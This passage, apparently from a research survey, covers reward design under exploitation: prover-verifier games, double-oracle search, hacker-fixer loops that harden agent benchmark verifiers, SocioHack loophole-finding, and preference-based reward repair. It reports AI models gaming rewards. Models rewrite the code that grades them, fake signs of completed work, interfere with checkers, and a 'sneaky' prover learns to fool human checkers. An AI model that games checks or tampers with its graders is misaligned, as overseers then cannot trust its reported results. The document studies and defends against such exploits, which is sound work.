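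This guarantee is stronger than Carroll's in one respect. Because the reward never exceeds the true result, the learner's average reward is a lower bound on how often it succeeds. The bound holds for a badly trained learner as well as for one that best-responds, and the designer doesn't need to know any action in advance. But a learner that can't find proofs gets no reward, so soundness alone doesn't ensure useful work.

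In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it. Suppose someone claims to taste a difference between two wines that seem identical to you. In each round, you secretly toss a coin to decide which wine to offer and ask which it is. A bluffer is right half the time, whatever strategy they use, so their chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds of a test is less than one in a million. A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a tiny probability.

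*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how Amit and colleagues apply this to AI in *Self-Proving Models*. A trained model must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier of each answer it gives. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover, while the model's success at convincing it holds only on average over the problems it receives.

### Verifiers that learn

Few tasks come with a hand-written verifier, so researchers have tried to train verifiers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks against each other. It trains the verifier to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and the prover to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the truth.

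Whether this works depends on the order of moves. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the equilibria are exactly the prover-verifier pairs with a complete and sound way of checking proofs. A verifier that could be fooled would do better by committing to a sound check, because the prover's best reply would then be to supply valid proofs wherever they exist. The result assumes that a sound and complete check is among the verifier's options.

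If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, because any information would help the verifier reject false claims. If both commit at the same time, the sound checks are still equilibria, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. The verifier benefits from moving first in the same way as a designer who commits to a reward.

In one experiment, the verifier had to judge the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. When a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover faced the same attack, none of its "yes" answers were correct. The test can't rule out false proofs that are hard to find.

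In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models solving school mathematics problems. They trained a helpful prover to give correct and convincing solutions, a sneaky prover to give wrong but convincing ones, and a smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Their theorem again assumes that the verifier moves first, and that the prover can choose any solution to each problem. A trained prover tries only some solutions, so Kirchner, Chen and colleagues claim only approximate soundness, against a limited set of attacks.

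As training progressed, people checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The method therefore makes honest solutions easier to check, but it also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. It also needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't yet show how to train a verifier for problems whose answers nobody knows.

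The helpful prover also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their tests, the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They add that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

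Kim and Lee's theorem also shows how much these results assume. The verifier makes no errors in equilibrium, but the proof that it can achieve this relies on a verifier that recognises every correct answer, and a small network that could do that would have little need for the prover's help.

Language models that act as verifiers without special training are weaker still. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another and then accept or reject its answer. The verdicts were informative on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, but little better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, because the verifier lacked the necessary knowledge. More rounds of questions help only if each round offers a fresh chance of catching an error, and a verifier that doesn't understand a flaw may miss it every time.

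### What a sound check leaves exposed

A proof checker is a program, and it may contain a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof. A learner that optimises against the checker millions of times is well placed to find such a bug. It may also exploit the programs around the checker. Language models that METR tested raised their scores by rewriting the code that graded them, and a model able to alter the file that records the checker's verdict could earn the reward without a proof. Designers can reduce these risks by keeping the core of the checker small enough for people to inspect, running it where the learner can't reach it, and confirming its verdicts with a second checker that other people wrote.

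The statement being proved is harder to protect. Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists, and rewards the learner for a program with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list has a valid proof of this, because the designer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The check is exact, but the statement is a proxy for what she wanted, and every earlier result about imperfect rewards applies to the difference between the two.

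The designer can correct a formal specification of sorting by adding one line. A large piece of software may need a specification so long that it contains mistakes, and nobody has formally specified what makes a room tidy or a clinical note useful.

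## Can the designer find the exploits before the learner does?

When a designer has no exact check for what she wants, she can look for flaws in her reward by acting as the learner. She commits to a reward, searches for the policy that scores highest under it, and examines what that policy does. If the policy exploits a flaw, she repairs the reward and searches again.

For the tidying robot, a search under reward A finds the sofa exploit. If the designer switches to the cupboard sensor, the next search finds the robot carrying one mug past it repeatedly, so she changes the reward to count each item only once. She doesn't have to imagine either exploit in advance, but she still needs to know when she can stop searching.

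### A search that proves it has finished

Zero-sum games have a method with a reliable stopping test. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that crosses a building while an adversary places hidden sensors to watch it. The possible routes and sensor placements can be too numerous to list, but each side can compute its best response to any fixed behaviour of the other. Their double-oracle method uses this ability:

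1. Start with one route and one sensor placement.
2. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the options on its list, possibly mixing them at random.
3. Find the best of all routes against the adversary's current mixture, and the best of all placements against the robot's current mixture.
4. Add both to the lists and return to step 2.

The third step also gives two bounds on the robot's expected cost in the full game. The lower bound is the cost of the robot's best route against the current sensors, and the upper bound is the cost of its current mixture against the adversary's best placement. When the bounds meet, neither side can improve, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. The method must stop because both sides have finitely many options.

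Suppose the robot can leave by one of two doors, the adversary can watch one door, and being seen carries a penalty of 1. The robot can also take a detour that the adversary can't watch, with a penalty of 0.8. Once both doors are on both lists, each side chooses between them with equal probability, and the expected penalty is 0.5. Neither side can do better by switching to another route or placement, so the method stops without adding the detour to the robot's list.

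On one map with 92 possible sensor placements, the method finished in 18 seconds, after 30 rounds, while solving the whole game directly took almost two and a half hours.

### What stopping shows in reward design

A designer can copy this procedure. She keeps a list of policies, picks the reward that would be best if the learner could choose only from that list, and searches for the learner's actual best response. If the search returns a policy already on the list, she stops. Unless another policy is equally good for the learner, she then knows what she will get from this reward, but another reward might still be better.

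Suppose her list contains a careless policy and an exploit, and the learner also has a thorough policy that she doesn't know about.

| Policy | True objective | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Exploit | −10 | 1 | 3 |
| Thorough (not on the list) | 10 | 2 | 4 |

Her list leads her to expect 5 under the first reward and −10 under the second. She picks the first, the search confirms that the careless policy is the best response, and she stops with 5. Under the second reward, the learner would have chosen the thorough policy, giving her 10.

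In a zero-sum game, giving the opponent another option never raises the designer's payoff, so a commitment that does badly against a short list of responses does at least as badly against the full list. But a learner that is indifferent to the designer's objective may have unlisted policies that help her.

Even knowing the best response to one reward requires an exact search, and a real training run may miss a policy that scores higher.

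The search is harder still when several learners respond to one another. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), Zhao, Trott and colleagues studied a principal, such as a government that sets taxes, whose choice creates a game among the agents. That game can have many equilibria, and a robust principal has to plan for the worst of them. Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general, and so is merely deciding whether any equilibrium is worse for the principal than the best one.

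Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable in smooth games, where one agent's choices have a limited effect on the others. Their algorithm uses no-regret learning, in which each agent keeps adjusting until its average shortfall from the best single action in hindsight is close to zero. The algorithm changes what the simulated agents are rewarded for to steer them towards equilibria that hurt the principal. In one class of games about shared resources such as roads, it finds an approximate equilibrium that does nearly 40% as much harm as the worst one, or more.

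The tested version replaces this learning rule with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the proof doesn't cover it. It still produced tax policies that raised welfare in a simulated economy by up to 15%, even with kinds of taxpayers it had not trained against.

### Hackers, fixers and solvers

Language models can now both search for exploits and fix them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common exploits are in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks that test AI agents on command-line computer work. Each task has a verifier, a program that checks the result and assigns the reward. They showed three leading models only the task description and instructed them to pass the verifier without doing the task.

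The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%. Some exploits left false signs that the work had been done, and others interfered with the programs that checked it. Many tasks had several unrelated exploits, so blocking one left the others open. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same number of successful exploits but counts 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the count rose from 13 to 47 of its 89 tasks.

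Zhong and colleagues used a loop with three language-model roles to repair the verifiers. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop discards the change if the solver fails. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers working on tasks with shared components can copy each other's repairs.

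Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. The attackers in the final tests were stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. They tried published exploits and also looked for their own.

| Benchmark and attacker | Published exploits | Attacker's own exploits | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
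| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

A weaker model's repairs to the verifier blocked every attack by two stronger models on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips. All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same verifier, so fixers on different tasks were repairing the same program, and the tests needed to cover only one task. The final verifier for that task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

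The figures for honest solutions on KernelBench depend on a repair made after the loop ended. To save time, the loop had used a fixed reference solution there instead of a model as the solver. That solution didn't use the standard method for submitting programs, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that method, and the final verifier rejected every honest solution the two models wrote. Given an example of a failed honest solution, a fixer then relaxed two checks, which restored the honest pass rate without letting any attacks through.

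The Terminal Bench tasks differ more from one another, and the repairs there blocked fewer attacks and rejected more honest work. Changing the verifier can't fix some of these tasks. One asks the agent to erase a file securely, but ordinary deletion looks the same from inside the test environment. The designer of this task needs a different way to observe the result, as does the robot's designer whose camera can't distinguish tidying from hiding.

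### Attackers that can read the verifier

In these tests, the weaker hacker could see the verifier's code, but the stronger attackers could not. Zeng and colleagues removed this advantage by testing the repaired verifiers against attackers with and without access to the code. They also used newer models and an improved loop. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code | Honest solutions accepted |
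|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 70% → 12% | 99% → 63% | 93% → 91% |
| KernelBench | 93% → 0% | 98% → 81% | 99% → 98% |
| SETA | 90% → 35% | 99% → 74% | 95% → 90% |

On KernelBench, the repaired verifier stopped every attack by an attacker without the code, but only about a fifth of the attacks by one with it. The verifier still had exploits that the attacker without the code didn't find.

A learner in training falls between these two attackers. It usually can't read the verifier's code, but it receives a reward after every attempt and can gradually discover what the verifier accepts. Zhong and colleagues' final attackers got no such feedback, so the low success rates of those without the code are weak evidence of how often a learner training against the verifier would succeed.

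Much of the improvement on Terminal Bench came before the loop made any repairs. Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier to a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files, which cut Opus 5's success rate without the code from 70% to 30%. Repeated repair then lowered it to 12%. When they collected up to 15 exploits and made one repair, with the same safeguards for honest work, the rate was 25%. The repeated loop does better because it also attacks each repair, but its gains shrink over time. Success with the code fell from 96% to 77% in the first two rounds and from 67% to 63% in the last five.

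A designer can tolerate an exploit that succeeds less often than honest work, because a learner that maximises its expected reward will then prefer honest work. On the repaired Terminal Bench tasks, Opus 5 passed 91% of the time when working honestly and 63% of the time when attacking with access to the code. But the loop included only tasks that its solver could do. On a task that is too hard for the learner, honest work gets no reward, so the best response is any exploit that sometimes works. The designer can reduce this incentive by rewarding the learner for showing that a task is impossible, if she can check the claim.

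### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose a designer runs an attacker 300 times against her reward and it never succeeds. If its success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01.$$

She can therefore be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds at most about 1% of the time. For large numbers of attempts, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

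The same calculation applies to the zero successes on KernelBench. Each model failed in all 49 attempts with its own exploits, so its success rate could still be almost 6%. Gemini's 133 failures with published exploits lower the limit to 2.2%, but they cover 15 strategies with about nine attempts each. Nine failures with a single strategy allow a success rate of up to 28%. The loop stops after three failures, which allow a rate of up to 63%.

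An exploit that seems negligibly rare in testing can matter in training. If an exploit works once in 100,000 attempts, 300 test attempts have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. A learner that makes a million attempts will find it about ten times, and training will make it more common each time.

The designer also has to count the tests she ran on earlier versions. Suppose she tries 20 repairs, each of which still lets 1% of attempts succeed, and tests each one with 300 attempts. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about 63%. She can correct for this by running a new set of attempts on the version she chooses.

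These figures apply only to the attackers tested, because a different attacker's success rate could be anything. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran two attackers on the same 49 programming tasks. An attack counted as a success if the program passed the task's tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 58%. Even rerunning the newer model exposed more tasks, since each run succeeded on 28 or 29 but three runs together covered 35. Some of the differences in behavior may be harmless. The success rates were 8% and 22% when counting only differences that appeared on inputs described in the task.

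Rajan also found that repairs need as much checking as rewards. Sixty-two percent of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference solution. A model judged seven exploitable tasks to be repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests, they blocked all the exploits in only one.

### Do the loopholes run out?

Closing the loopholes a designer finds may lead a learner to new ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations on subjects such as insider trading and airline tickets, without the amendments authorities later made to close loopholes. A language model proposes strategies, and a simulator scores the results. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the program adds a written rule against it, and later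 strategies that break the rule earn nothing.

Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but after training its strategies matched 61% of the real amendments. Liu, Mou and colleagues continued for 100 rounds in five environments, and new loopholes kept appearing, with totals of 12 to 65 per environment. Many of the new rules banned the wording of a strategy instead of its mechanism, so the model could follow them and still exploit the same weakness.

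Using a KL penalty to keep the learner close to its starting point didn't help much either. In three environments, the share of known loopholes found was 67% to 73% with the penalty and 70% without it. The penalty holds back only behaviour that was rare to begin with, and samples from the untrained model already matched 54% of the amendments in the full set of 32 environments.

These results are less discouraging for the hacker-fixer loop than they seem. SocioHack's patches add sentences to the instructions but leave the scoring unchanged, so the underlying behaviour is still rewarded, whereas the hacker-fixer loop changes the program that gives the reward. The patches also had some effect, since scores usually peaked early and many later loopholes earned less. Liu, Mou and colleagues say that their negative results apply to the defences they tried, which didn't include human review or formal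 checking of the rules. However, the attackers in the tests of the hacker-fixer loop never trained against the repaired verifiers, whereas SocioHack's learner did train against its patches.

A more general problem with patching is that removing the learner's top-ranked exploit doesn't move the intended policy to the top. As agents take on longer tasks with more tools, the number of possible exploits grows enormously, and more powerful training searches them more thoroughly. If that search keeps improving and people don't get better at patching by hand, they will fall behind.

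Automated repair partly solves the problem, since better models also make better fixers. But repair still requires information about which behaviour people would accept. A learner can collect as much reward as its computing budget allows, whereas judgements about unfamiliar behaviour ultimately come from people and are scarce. Without those judgements, the learner and the fixer can converge on the wrong standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this risk for evaluators that are updated together with the policy, since both can settle on shared shortcuts without outside grounding.

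In defence of patching, recognising an exploit is often easier than inventing one, and the fixer can consult a record of every earlier exploit. Many current exploits are also so blatant that anyone who looked would object to them. Patching may therefore work for a long time against a limited learner, if it keeps exploits harder to find than honest solutions. But a learner that always finds the best response will use even a single remaining exploit if it scores higher than honest work.

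### Learning repairs from comparisons

If human judgement is scarce, a designer should use it where the learner is exploiting the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method that does this, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It trains a learner on the current reward, then shows a person pairs of attempts, one by the learner and one by a reference policy. The person says which is better. The method uses the answers to fit a correction $g$, which it adds to the original proxy:

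$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{proxy}}+g.$$

It then trains a learner on the new reward and repeats the process.

Many corrections to the proxy can fit the same human preferences. Under reward A, hiding everything earns 10 and honest tidying earns 8. If a person prefers the honest attempt, the method could raise the reward for tidying or lower the reward for hiding. It favours lowering the reward of the worse attempt, because proxies often fail by overvaluing something. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method generally leaves both rewards unchanged. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, so a proxy with other kinds of errors can still be repaired.

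One version of the method has a regret bound. Regret here is the shortfall from the truly best policy, added up over $T$ rounds. If the true return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and people's choices follow a standard statistical model, then with known transition probabilities the regret is at most about

$$C\,d\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and four times as many rounds halve the bound on it. To achieve this, the method sometimes sets aside the reference policy and compares the two policies that would teach it most, chosen from those that could still be the best.

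The constant $C$ can be very large because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible return and reaches about 22,000 when that return is 10. The bound also doesn't cover an exploit whose harm lies outside the known features.

The version used in the experiments always compares the learner with the reference policy, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it. It has only the modest guarantee mentioned earlier, that if the learner's policy stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds because the repaired reward must agree with people's comparisons of the two policies. If the reference policy were better, the repaired reward would rank it higher and the learner would have changed its policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements, a comparison of every relevant pair of attempts, and an exact best response.

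The experiments covered the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks described earlier. In all four, the method beat the reference policy and did at least as well as every alternative, including methods that learn a reward from scratch. It also worked with a random reference policy. But the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people would recognise the exploits.

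A repaired reward can also fail when training runs longer. In the glucose task, the final reward worked well for the length of training used during the repairs, but longer training eventually made the true results worse. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks.
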